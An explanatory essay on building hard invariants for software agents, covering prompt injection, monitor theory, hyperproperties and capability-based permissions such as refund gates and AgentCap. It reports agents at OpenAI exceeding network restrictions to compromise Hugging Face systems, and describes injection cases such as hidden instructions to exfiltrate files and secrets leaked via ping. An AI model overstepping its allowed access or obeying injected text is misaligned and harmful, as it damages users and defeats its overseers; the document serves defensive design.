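# Where hard invariants for software agents could come from

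## What a hard invariant is and why software agents do not get one for free

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and run cloud services. An agent with access to mail, files, databases or payment systems can do harm, by mistake or because someone has misled it. Its developers therefore want hard invariants, which are statements about the system that stay true whatever the model produces. For example, "No refund exceeds the price of the order" can be a hard invariant as long as something other than the model enforces it.

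Engineers who reason about robots, aircraft or bridges already have some hard invariants to work with. For example, a vehicle cannot stop faster than friction allows, and a proof that it keeps its distance from pedestrians can rely on that. File systems and payment services have no comparable built-in limits for the things their owners care about. Somebody has to build each limit, and the candidates (unforgeable permissions, programming-language types, formal policies, spending caps, the ability to undo an action) differ a good deal in what they guarantee.

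Let *I* be a statement about the state of the system, and let *A* be a list of assumptions, such as that the operating system works as documented. Then *I* is a hard invariant under *A* if, for every input the model could read and every sequence of outputs it could produce, *I* holds in every state the system reaches while *A* holds. Holding for almost every output, or for every output in a test set, is not enough. If an assumption in *A* is false, the invariant may fail.

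### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, a January 2026 post, the Amazon Web Services engineer Marc Brooker defines an agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model only turns text into more text, so to affect anything outside itself it must emit a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments. Software outside the model carries out the request and appends the result to the text the model receives next, and the loop repeats. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a text file summarizing what recent emails mention about an event. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves messages and writes the summary to local storage, all through tool calls.

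The results return to the same stream of text that holds the user's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, where the model treats text in the data an agent reads as an instruction. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a researcher who asks an agent to summarise several papers. One paper contains instructions, hidden in white text on a white background, to read sensitive files and send them away before finishing the summary. The model receives everything as tokens, which are fragments of text, and passes them all through the same computation. The markers that separate "system" text from "user" text are tokens too, so an attacker can type them. The input therefore contains no unforgeable record of where each sentence came from.

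Bhattarai and Vu argue that any system that separates commands from data by content alone will treat some attacker-controlled content as a command, because the attacker writes in the same medium that the classifier reads. They only sketch a proof, and the result is nearly true by definition. They don't estimate how hard the successful text is to find, and they state that the result does not predict the compromise of every deployment. It is still evidence against any deterministic guarantee from training alone. Databases had the same problem with SQL injection, in which text from a web form ran as a database command. The fix was a query format that sends the command and the user's text through separate channels.

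However, agents cannot ignore every instruction they find in data without losing much of their usefulness. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool documentation is meant to change an agent's behaviour. An agent summarising one bug report may also rightly go on to read another that the first depends on.

### Why good training gives only a tendency

Developers train models to resist injected instructions, and the results have improved quickly. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

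Such figures depend heavily on where the model works. In a constrained coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts. VentureBeat reported that when the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. The slower climb suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so the average is a poor guide to any particular deployment.

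More training data does not reliably make agents resistant to prompt injection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reported that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A larger collection may contain many copies of the same attack. In November 2026, *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security vendor PromptArmor, recorded successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. A security vendor has an interest in finding such attacks, but the results still suggest that training has not solved the problem.

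Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a model trained never to do X will comply only with some probability, which depends on the inputs and the context. A check that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still allows 1%, and an attacker can choose requests to find the ones that get through. Removing randomness from the model's output does not solve this. Researchers from Google and several universities note in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that even a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can give a forbidden answer to slightly different text. A model can also propose a forbidden action without an attacker, through error or because training gave it the wrong aims.

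Lowering the attack success rate is worthwhile. But an attacker who made fifteen attempts against each of a hundred set-ups like those in the Gray Swan test would expect to breach about two of them, so no proof can rely on attacks being impossible.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out what stronger assurance would require. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Evaluators spent several months on ChatGPT, for example, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. As a comparison, they cite bridges built in the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

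The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a self-driving car, the world model covers the car's other components, the people and objects around it, the road and the weather, and the specification is an ordered set of driving rules. The certificate may be a formal proof or a proven upper limit on the probability of failure.

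A safety proof that holds "according to the world model" applies to reality only as far as the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and *n* is a thousand, that lower bound is about 37%, so even a flawless proof over a fairly good model can give weak assurance.

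"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would give. Level 0 has no explicit world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires formal verification that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical law, which means it may omit detail but must cover everything that could happen. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. Some rules for software can reach this last level. A rule about what a program emits, such as "no refund request above $500 leaves this program", needs no model of customers, whereas a rule about outcomes, such as "no customer suffers a loss", needs a detailed one.

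### What physics supplies

Physical law makes a good foundation for hard invariants because nobody administers or updates it. No message to a robot can suspend friction, for example. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extend this idea to very capable AI in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking one is easy. A verifier for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI can therefore write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, as long as it does not write the checker.

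They also propose hardware that runs only programs with such a proof attached. They write that the hardware's guarantees would be "analogous to immutable laws of physics" for the software on it, so running non-compliant code on the chip would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine.

Tegmark and Omohundro also hold that proof is probably the only safe basis. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a capable adversary may well find out how. This follows if the axioms describe the machine completely. If the description is incomplete, a proof may be missing for that reason alone. A proof that does exist covers only the attacks that the description allows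 for.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's concern that a design that is provably safe under current physics may no longer be provably safe when physicists next revise the theory. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's best theories are accurate within known domains (quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to contemporary AI systems) and that the specification can require the system to stay inside those domains. This reply seems sufficient for machines of ordinary size and energy. A more practical limit is that physics alone does not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, as they concede in a footnote, and it settles even less about questions such as whether to issue a refund.

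### Laws that people write

Software has laws of a sort. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divide​s the environments of AI agents into physical, digital, social and scientific ones, according to the laws that govern change in each. The digital laws include program semantics (what a piece of code does when it runs), the contracts of programming interfaces, file-system logic, network protocols and state machines. A state machine lists the conditions a program can be in and the permitted moves between them. For example, an order might go from "paid" to "refunded" and then be unable to change again. These laws are largely deterministic, though they branch a great deal through error codes, permission checks and edge cases. Predictions about them are easy to test, since anyone with the program can run it and compare the results.

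Chu and colleagues are concerned with errors of prediction, so a model violates a digital law in their sense when it predicts a response from an interface that does not exist. The running software does not violate its own semantics, because it does what its code specifies, even where its owner never wanted that. A rule can also be exact and still useless, as in a case Tegmark and Omohundro mention from well before AI agents. For 15 years, the code that guarded US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000.

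People also change digital laws. When a supplier releases a new version of an interface or an administrator widens a permission, a proof that relied on the old rule no longer holds, and no one notices. An agent with the right access can even change the laws itself, whereas a robot cannot change gravity. But designers can also choose digital laws that have no physical equivalent, such as a short program that keeps a refund below the purchase price.

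### Four tests for a law-like constraint

A constraint on an agent can stand in for a physical law to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. It holds for every output the model could produce.
2. Every relevant action passes through it.
3. A machine can check whether an action complies.
4. The agent cannot alter it.

Instructions in a prompt fail the first test, and so does a second language model that screens the first model's output, because suitable text can mislead both models.

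Security engineers call the second property complete mediation, and real systems often lack it. The coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran *ping*, a command that tests network connections, without asking. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in the address that *ping* looked up, which sent them to the attacker's server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also covers an incident at OpenAI that no outside attacker directed. Agents in internal training and evaluation runs had some model-level safeguards turned off. Their direct network connections were restricted, but they could still use a shared service for software packages. That service could make outside requests for them, and the agents used it to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company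 that hosts AI models.

"At most the purchase price" passes the third test, but "do not share sensitive data" fails it because someone must first decide what counts as sensitive. A flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app illustrates the fourth test. A malicious document or website could plant instructions in the app's long-term memory that made it send all the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. Any safety rule stored in that memory could have been rewritten just as easily.

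### A customer-service agent and its refund rule

A customer-service agent might read mail, look up orders, issue refunds and write to a database. Under a rule Brooker offers, no refund may exceed the original purchase price, and each order may be refunded only once. If order *o* cost *p(o)*, the agent can refund at most the sum of *p(o)* over all orders. That bound holds whatever a hostile email persuades the model to attempt.

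Brooker puts rules of this kind in a gateway, the only opening in an otherwise closed environment; network controls stop the agent from sending traffic anywhere else. A program in that position is a gate. It sits outside the model and allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action before the action takes effect. Bhattarai and Vu divide the work into three phases. For example, the model might propose, in a fixed format, a refund of $80 on a certain order. A deterministic program with no language model then looks up the order, finds a price of $60 and no earlier refund, and denies the request. The wording of the customer's email does not affect this decision. If the model had proposed $60, a trusted adapter would have turned the proposal into the actual call to the payment service.

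Brooker's example policy is simpler than this rule. It lets one named user process refunds below 500, and everything it needs is in the request or the user's credentials. The full rule also needs the price and the refund history. If the gate takes these from the model, the rule prevents nothing, because the model can supply any price. If the gate takes them from a table the agent can write to, the agent can raise an order's price and then refund the larger sum, and the gate will approve the payment even though its code is correct. The fourth test therefore applies as much to the data a rule uses as to the rule itself.

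An invariant's trusted base is all the software, hardware and people that must work correctly for the invariant to hold. For the refund rule, the base includes the gate and its policy, the price table, the record of past refunds, the isolation that closes other routes to the payment service, the operating system, and every employee who can edit any of these. The software may have faults, which is a reason to keep the base small. The model is not part of the base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats an ordinary process, and asks for a security argument that holds across models. The company can then replace the model without redoing the argument.

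The agent can still do damage without breaking the rule, and any gate is limited in what it can enforce. A hostile email might trigger a full refund on every order in the database, and the rule would permit each one. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation security, which concerns forbidden actions, from overall safety, which includes harm from permitted ones. The refund rule also doesn't cover the agent's emails. An email promising a customer a $500 voucher wouldn't break it, and the company may feel bound to honour the promise.

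## What a check on each action can enforce

A gate can use only the actions the agent has already taken in the current run and the one it now proposes. It has no information about what the agent will do later or what it would have done if the mailbox had held different mail. Both gaps limit what a gate can enforce. Computer scientists worked out most of the consequences for ordinary programs, starting with Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000).

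Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and the access checks in an operating system are examples. Compilers are excluded because they analyse a program's text and so learn about all its possible runs, whereas a monitor has to judge each run by itself. A monitor has to reject an unacceptable sequence of steps even if later steps might have put things right, because the program could halt before taking them. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider derived from these conditions that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

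### Bad prefixes

A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a run that violates the policy no matter how the run continues. A policy is a safety property if every run that violates it starts with a bad prefix.

Suppose a rule forbids an agent from sending anything after its access is revoked. The agent reads a file, sends an email, loses its access, reads another file and sends another email. After four steps the run could still comply, since the agent might never send anything again. The fifth step completes a bad prefix, because no later step can undo the violation. A gate can enforce this rule with one bit of memory, which it sets when access is revoked. Once the bit is set, the gate refuses every send. For the rule that each order may be refunded only once, a bad prefix ends with the second refund of some order, so the gate needs a list of the orders already refunded.

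"Safety" is a technical term here and has little to do with harm. For example, "never send mail on a Tuesday" is a safety property, but "every patient eventually gets a reply" is not, because a reply could still come however long a patient has waited.

Schneider points out two features of safety properties. Forbidding more actions never violates one, so a gate that refuses too much is less useful but still upholds the policy. Monitors that run together enforce all their policies at once, so a company can write its rules separately. The rules still depend on complete mediation, so a ban on sending works only if it covers every way a program can send something, including obscure ones such as the *ping* command in Claude Code.

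*VIGIL* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for agent skills, which are packaged instructions and tools that extend what an agent does. The gate's rules can refer to the order and history of tool calls, and it checks the whole run so far against them. Because the recorded run is finite, each decision reduces to one logical formula, which a standard solver checks.

### Ray's theorem

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the theory to agents that use tools. Their actions often cannot be undone and carry data, such as recipients and amounts, with an unlimited range of possible values. Ray's gate also blocks an action without stopping the agent, which can then propose another.

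Ray requires a gate to be both sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the actions it lets through never violate the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it passes all of the agent's proposals unchanged whenever they all comply. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, because a gate that blocks everything is sound for any safety property that some run satisfies.

Theorem 1 covers every policy that at least one run satisfies. A sound and transparent gate exists for such a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory can recognise the policy's good prefixes, which are the finite histories that contain no bad prefix. The memory has a finite set of internal states, a fixed number of registers that each hold a value such as a name, and counters, including one for each recipient or other key. The gate may also use the answers to fixed yes-or-no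 questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. The theorem assumes these answers are correct, and Ray treats fallible judges separately.

One half of the proof constructs the gate. Suppose the policy is a safety property and an automaton, an abstract machine with the memory just described, recognises the policy's good prefixes. The gate runs this automaton alongside the agent and checks which state each proposed action would lead to. If the state is bad, the gate blocks the action and the automaton stays in its current state. Otherwise, the gate allows the action and the automaton enters the new state. The history of completed actions is therefore always a good prefix, so the gate is sound. A compliant agent never proposes an action that leads to a bad state, so the gate is also transparent.

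The other half assumes a gate that is sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Some infinite run *x* then violates the policy, even though every finite part of *x* could continue into a compliant run. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of *x* one by one. Some compliant run begins with the same ten actions as *x*, and transparency requires the gate to allow all ten in that run. At the tenth action, the gate has the same information in both runs, so it also allows the tenth action of *x*. The same argument applies to every action, so the gate allows all of *x*. Since *x* violates the policy, the gate is not sound, which contradicts the assumption.

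The memory condition follows because the gate itself can serve as the recogniser. A finite history is good exactly when the gate, run on that history, allows every action in it.

Ray's written proof has a gap in the second half. The paper defines soundness as the absence of bad prefixes, but *x* has none. Under that definition, a gate that allowed everything would count as sound for any policy without bad prefixes. The argument works if soundness means, as it usually does, that the run the gate lets through obeys the policy.

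Ray also shows that a gate cannot enforce more policies by making random decisions or by replacing one action with another. Replacement may still preserve some utility. For example, a gate could reduce an $80 refund to the permitted $60 instead of refusing it.

The memory condition rules out many simple gates. A gate that judges each tool call in isolation cannot enforce the revocation rule unless something else records the revocation. A daily limit on payments to each recipient requires a counter for each recipient and day, plus a trusted clock. A gate with unlimited memory and computing power can enforce any safety property if a program can decide whether a given finite history violates it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) corrected Schneider's account to include a requirement of this kind.

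### Payments that need a later confirmation

Suppose the rule is that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. A run in which the agent pays and then does other things forever violates the rule, but the violation is not certain at any finite point, because the confirmation could still come. The rule is therefore not a safety property. The gate has to decide as soon as the agent proposes its first payment. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed it. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and the gate cannot take the money back.

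A monitor that can hold actions back can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that appear to accept an action but store it, then release it once the sequence turns out to be acceptable. Such a monitor can enforce the payment rule by keeping each payment in a buffer and sending it only if the agent confirms. Ligatti and colleagues proved that these monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some other policies.

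They also say that the method fails when the program needs a real response to an action before the monitor has decided whether to allow it. A monitor cannot pretend to have sent an email, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then decide not to send it. Agents often depend on such responses because each tool result shapes the next step. A payment still held in a buffer, for example, cannot produce a real receipt.

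Overlapping obligations cause another problem. Ligatti and colleagues consider the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens a new resource before closing the last one, it may eventually close every resource, but at least one is always open. The monitor then never reaches a point where it can safely release the actions it has stored. Payments that each need their own confirmation would cause the same problem, at least if the monitor has to keep the actions in their original order.

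*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) shows that adding a deadline to a delivery requirement does not let a monitor enforce it. "Deliver within three time units of a request" is a safety property, since nothing can reverse the violation once a delivery is late. But the paper separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. When the deadline arrives without a delivery, the monitor has nothing to block. In contrast, a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure", because it can refuse the login.

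Designers can sometimes reverse the order and require confirmation before payment. That rule is a safety property and easy to enforce, though it blocks agents that would have paid first and confirmed later. When the duty has to come after the action, software can track whether the agent fulfils it. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may install software only if it takes on a duty to notify the head of information security. The gate permits the installation and includes the duty in the tool result. A separate component records a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. This detects a missed notification but does not prevent one, so "the agent always notifies" is not a hard invariant.

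### Finding out whether a rule ever forbids anything

A rule with a mistake in one of its conditions may never block any action, and its owner may go on relying on it. A useful tool would read a rule and report whether any sequence of actions could break it. Ray calls a rule nontrivial if some sequence of actions could break it.

For some kinds of rule, no tool can decide in every case whether the rule can ever forbid anything. Ray considers rules with two counters that the rule can raise, lower and test for zero. Two such counters and a list of simple instructions can carry out any computation, and no program can decide for every such machine whether it halts. Ray turns each machine into a rule whose internal state advances by one instruction every time the agent takes a certain harmless action, with the halt instruction as the forbidden state. The rule can forbid something exactly when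 the machine halts, so a tool that worked for every rule would solve the halting problem. A gate can still enforce any of these rules, because it only has to execute one instruction per action.

The question becomes decidable if the counters only rise, if the rule compares each counter only with fixed numbers, and if the counter for one recipient has no bearing on another recipient. Two simplifications then make the analysis finite:

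- **Large totals become one case.** Once a total has passed a cap of 500 it never comes back below it, so the tool can treat every value above 500 as the same value.
- **One recipient is enough.** If some run breaks the rule for a particular recipient, the part of the run that concerns that recipient breaks the rule on its own. The tool therefore has to follow only one.

The remaining search is in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The check is therefore possible in principle, but it may still take exponential time. Ray also compared the simplified and full versions by brute force on small cases, with caps up to three and runs up to five steps, but did not test real company policies.

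These restrictions allow many useful rules, including spending caps for each recipient, quotas, login before access, and the ban on sending after revocation. They exclude "total refunds never exceed total sales" because it compares two counters. Ray notes that if rules may compare counters freely, even counters that only rise can be as powerful as counters that also fall, and the question becomes undecidable again.

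### Policies that one run cannot settle

Some policies concern the relation between runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of its possible runs. An ordinary policy specifies which runs are acceptable, and a system complies if all its runs are. A hyperproperty specifies which sets of runs are acceptable. For example, requiring the average response time in each run to be under one second is an ordinary policy, but requiring this only of the average over all runs is a hyperproperty, because many fast runs can make up for a slow one.

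Secrecy often works this way too. Noninterference, a standard definition of secrecy, requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. Determining whether a secret influenced an output requires knowing what the output would have been with a different secret.

For some hyperproperties, blocking more runs can cause a violation. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may print 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but removing the runs that print a fixed 0 or 1 leaves a program that always prints the secret.

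### The scheduling assistant

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to the checks that agent software makes on each tool call. In its example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share which slots are free, but not why other slots are busy. In one run, a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot contains a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, so each offer is harmless by itself. But a colleague who knew the pattern could infer the interview from the offer of slot 11.

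Pandey and colleagues state the rule as a condition on pairs of runs. For a run *t*, let low(*t*) be the request and other unrestricted inputs, and let hi(*t*) be the private context. *D* picks out the part of that context which may influence what the agent discloses. Let obs(*t*) be what the agent discloses, and let *α* pick out the features of it that matter to the policy. For every two runs *t* and *t*′ of the agent:

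*If low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).*

In the example, *D* keeps the free or busy status of each slot and drops the reasons, and *α* keeps the slots offered. The two runs have the same request and the same free slots, but the slots offered differ, so together the runs violate the condition.

A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any of these violations. Any run agrees with itself, so an agent that could produce only that run would satisfy the condition, and flagging the run would be a false alarm. Since this is true of every run, the monitor can never flag anything. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it applies to every monitor of single runs, including one built on a far better model.

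A gate can still prevent the leak by refusing every disclosure after the agent has read the reasons, but an assistant that opens a full calendar could then schedule hardly anything. Pandey and colleagues also suggest comparing runs, either during operation or in a later audit. Another option is to generate the offer from the free-or-busy view alone, which requires an extra execution and gives up whatever use the reasons might have had. This option suits a hard invariant best, because a short program can strip out the reasons and nobody then has to detect their influence.

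Comparing runs is also less conclusive for a language model than for a deterministic program. A model that picks between slots 10 and 11 at random will sometimes offer different slots in matching runs, which breaks the condition without revealing the private reasons. A better requirement for such a model is that the probabilities of its offers do not depend on those reasons. Pandey and colleagues show that no finite sample of runs can settle this with certainty for every possible agent. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defence that acts only on tool calls and their results, uses a probabilistic form of noninterference as "the yardstick we measure against, not a property we claim".

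### Nine judges and one leaking pair

Pandey and colleagues tested whether language models acting as per-action checks would miss the scheduling leak in practice. They used nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model judged the runs step by step in ten versions of the scenario, three times each, for 30 trials per model.

Eight of the nine models never blocked a step of the leaking pair. Kimi-K2.6 blocked one in 3 trials, but it also blocked a step in 1 of 30 control trials, in which both runs offered the same slot. DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked a step in 2 control trials. All nine models blocked an openly injected instruction to forward data outside in every trial, so they were not simply lenient. When given both runs together, eight models flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

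The theorem implies that a judge without false alarms will miss the leak. The experiment also shows that general caution does not lead current models to block such steps. The comparison was easier than in a real deployment, because the researchers had already constructed two matching runs, while a deployed assistant has only one calendar.

The researchers also tested whether an agent leaks in this way without being scripted to. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task 80 times, changing only the hidden reason, and found no leak, which puts the rate for this task at no more than 3.7% per run with 95% confidence. Their initial analysis had reported a significant leak because a program counted a word in the replies, but the offered slots were identical. An audit of this kind therefore depends on choosing *α* well.

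### What a single run still reveals

Most of the policy that Pandey and colleagues study can be checked without comparing runs. The agent should stay within the user's task, disclose only what the purpose allows, respect limits on where data comes from, keep to what the user consented to, and recheck delegated authority before using it. They divide the possible failures into eight classes. With enough information, a monitor that checks each run on its own can detect six of them exactly. It can cover a seventh, which concerns the flow of labelled data, if it also blocks some compliant runs. It cannot cover the eighth, the influence of private context on disclosures, as in the scheduling example.

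They also rated six existing safeguards from their published designs, without running the code. None of the six compares one run with another. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none of the eight classes, and the two strongest systems, Fides and SAFEFLOW, covered seven.

A live experiment on consent shows that a gate can enforce more when it keeps track of earlier disclosures. An agent built on Qwen3-30B was given a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. Without a guard, the agent went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it went over in 20 of 60, a difference well within chance. With a guard that tracked the total disclosed and refused anything beyond the limit, it never went over. Another model, Gemma-4, stayed within the limit in all 60 runs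 even without a guard, so the size of the problem varies by model.

The successful guard enforces a cumulative limit. By Ray's theorem, a gate can do this because exceeding the limit completes a bad prefix. The guard blocked none of 60 harmless control runs and none of 60 further runs in which the agent had no reason to overstep. For each set, the rate of false blocks is therefore below about 5% with 95% confidence.

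## Capabilities that limit what an agent can reach

A capability system limits which requests an agent can make, whereas a gate judges the requests it does make. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants a specified use of it. In a pure capability system, a program can affect only the things it holds references to, so an agent with no reference to the payroll database cannot access it, whatever the model outputs.

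### Access lists and references

Most operating systems and cloud services record permissions in access lists, which name the users who may use each file or account. When a program requests a resource by name, the system checks whether the program's user is on the list. This gives the program ambient authority, which is permission that applies to everything it does without being named in the request. An agent that runs under an employee's account can open every file the employee can open, including files unrelated to its task.

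*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) describes a design for computers that run many users' programs at once. Each running program has its own list of capabilities. Each entry names an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies how the program may use it. The operating system keeps the list, so a program cannot give itself a new entry.

Access lists and capability lists can record the same permissions. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each resource, an access list stores a column and a capability list stores a row. They differ in what a request contains. Under an access list, the request contains the resource's name, which anyone can write, and the system looks up the permission separately. A capability contains both the name and the permission.

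### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows why this matters with a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

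The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own directory, but some users had good reasons to write there. It could refuse to write to a list of sensitive files, but someone would have to add each new one. The engineers added a way for the compiler to indicate whether it was acting for itself or for the user, but some programs needed more than two such roles. Hardy's last written version of the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

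With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a reference to the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file has no reference to it, so they can't pass one to the compiler. The compiler writes debugging output through the user's reference and statistics through its own, so it never has to determine whose permission applies.

An agent that reads strangers' mail while holding a company's payment permissions is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler. The compiler was an ordinary program, so once it had two references, its code would use the right one each time. A language model may instead follow instructions in an email and use the wrong one. Capabilities therefore protect an agent mainly by limiting which references it holds when it reads hostile text.

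### Creating, passing on and withdrawing references

The program that creates an object holds the first reference to it and can delegate by passing the reference on. It can also attenuate the reference, which means passing on a weaker version and never a stronger one. To do this, the holder can put a small program in front of the object to forward only some requests, such as reads. The recipient gets a reference to the small program, which can do no more than its maker could.

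Capability systems can revoke access, even though a giver cannot take back a reference after handing it over. Alice can give Bob a reference to a forwarding program and keep a switch that turns the program off. Once she turns it off, Bob still has his reference, but the program no longer forwards his requests. Researchers had published supposed proofs that capability systems could not support revocation. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that this analysis considered only changes to who holds which reference and left out the behaviour of the programs in between.

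*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) built these patterns into a general account of how separately written programs can cooperate without damaging each other. Miller distinguishes permission, what a program may do directly, from authority, everything it can bring about, including through other programs. A clerk without a key to the safe still has authority over its contents if a colleague opens it on request. Each program should have only the authority its job requires.

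A program can get a reference to an object only by starting with the reference, creating the object, or receiving the reference from a program that already has it. An engineer can therefore draw the programs and references as a graph and find an upper limit on what the agent could ever reach. If nothing connects the agent's part of the graph to the payroll database, no sequence of messages will give the agent access to it.

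A missing reference therefore resembles a physical barrier, in that it blocks access without relying on any program to classify a request correctly. But software has to keep references unforgeable, and the agent must have no other way to reach the resource. An agent that can also run arbitrary commands or read passwords from files can get around the barrier.

### A reference that refunds one order

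The customer-service agent's refund rule still lets a hostile email trigger a refund on every order in the database. Capabilities can reduce that loss. When a customer signs in and complains about order 4417, the shop's ordinary software creates a reference that allows one refund on that order, up to its price. The agent's refund tool then takes an amount but no order number. An email that demands a refund for order 9120 fails because the agent can't tell the tool which order to refund.

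Let *H* be the set of orders for which the software has issued references. The agent can refund at most the total price of the orders in *H*, rather than of every order in the database. The model must not influence *H*. If the software issued a reference for any order number the model found in an email, the email's author would choose which orders the agent could refund.

The model should not see the underlying credential, since it could copy the secret string into an outgoing message. Software outside the model can keep the credential and show the model a label, such as "refund-1", that works only in that agent's session. The agent could give a helper a version of the label limited to $20 in refunds. When the shop closes the complaint, both the original label and the limited version stop working.

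Common agent software does not work like this by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the agent is allowed to use the values it passes to a tool. An agent with a refund tool can therefore choose both the payment to refund and the amount.

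Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a scripted tool call in place of a compromised model's output. The call asked LangChain to replace a merchant's payout account with an attacker's in a simulated payment system, and LangChain's default code made the change. A gate with an operator's list of verified accounts refused the same call. A companion benchmark measured how often models propose such calls when the injected request looks like part of the user's task. The average rates were 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models.

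### How AgentCap issues and checks permissions

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that gives an agent a short-lived permission for each tool call. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a developer writes a policy that lists each tool's action, resource and permitted purposes, along with a time limit and a maximum number of calls.
2. The agent proposes a call and declares a purpose.
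3. A policy engine outside the model checks the proposal. Among other things, the policy must permit the declared purpose, the agent must already hold any permissions this one depends on, and the new permission must not complete a forbidden combination.
4. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed token for that agent, session, action, resource and purpose. Any change to the token invalidates the signature.
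5. A gateway in front of the tool checks the signature, the expiry time, the remaining calls, the identity of the agent and whether anyone has revoked the token. It also checks that the call matches the token's action and resource, and then forwards it.

In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must first hold a token for reading the balance. The engine also rejects a recipient that appeared only in untrusted text, such as the description of an incoming transaction, but accepts one that the user named.

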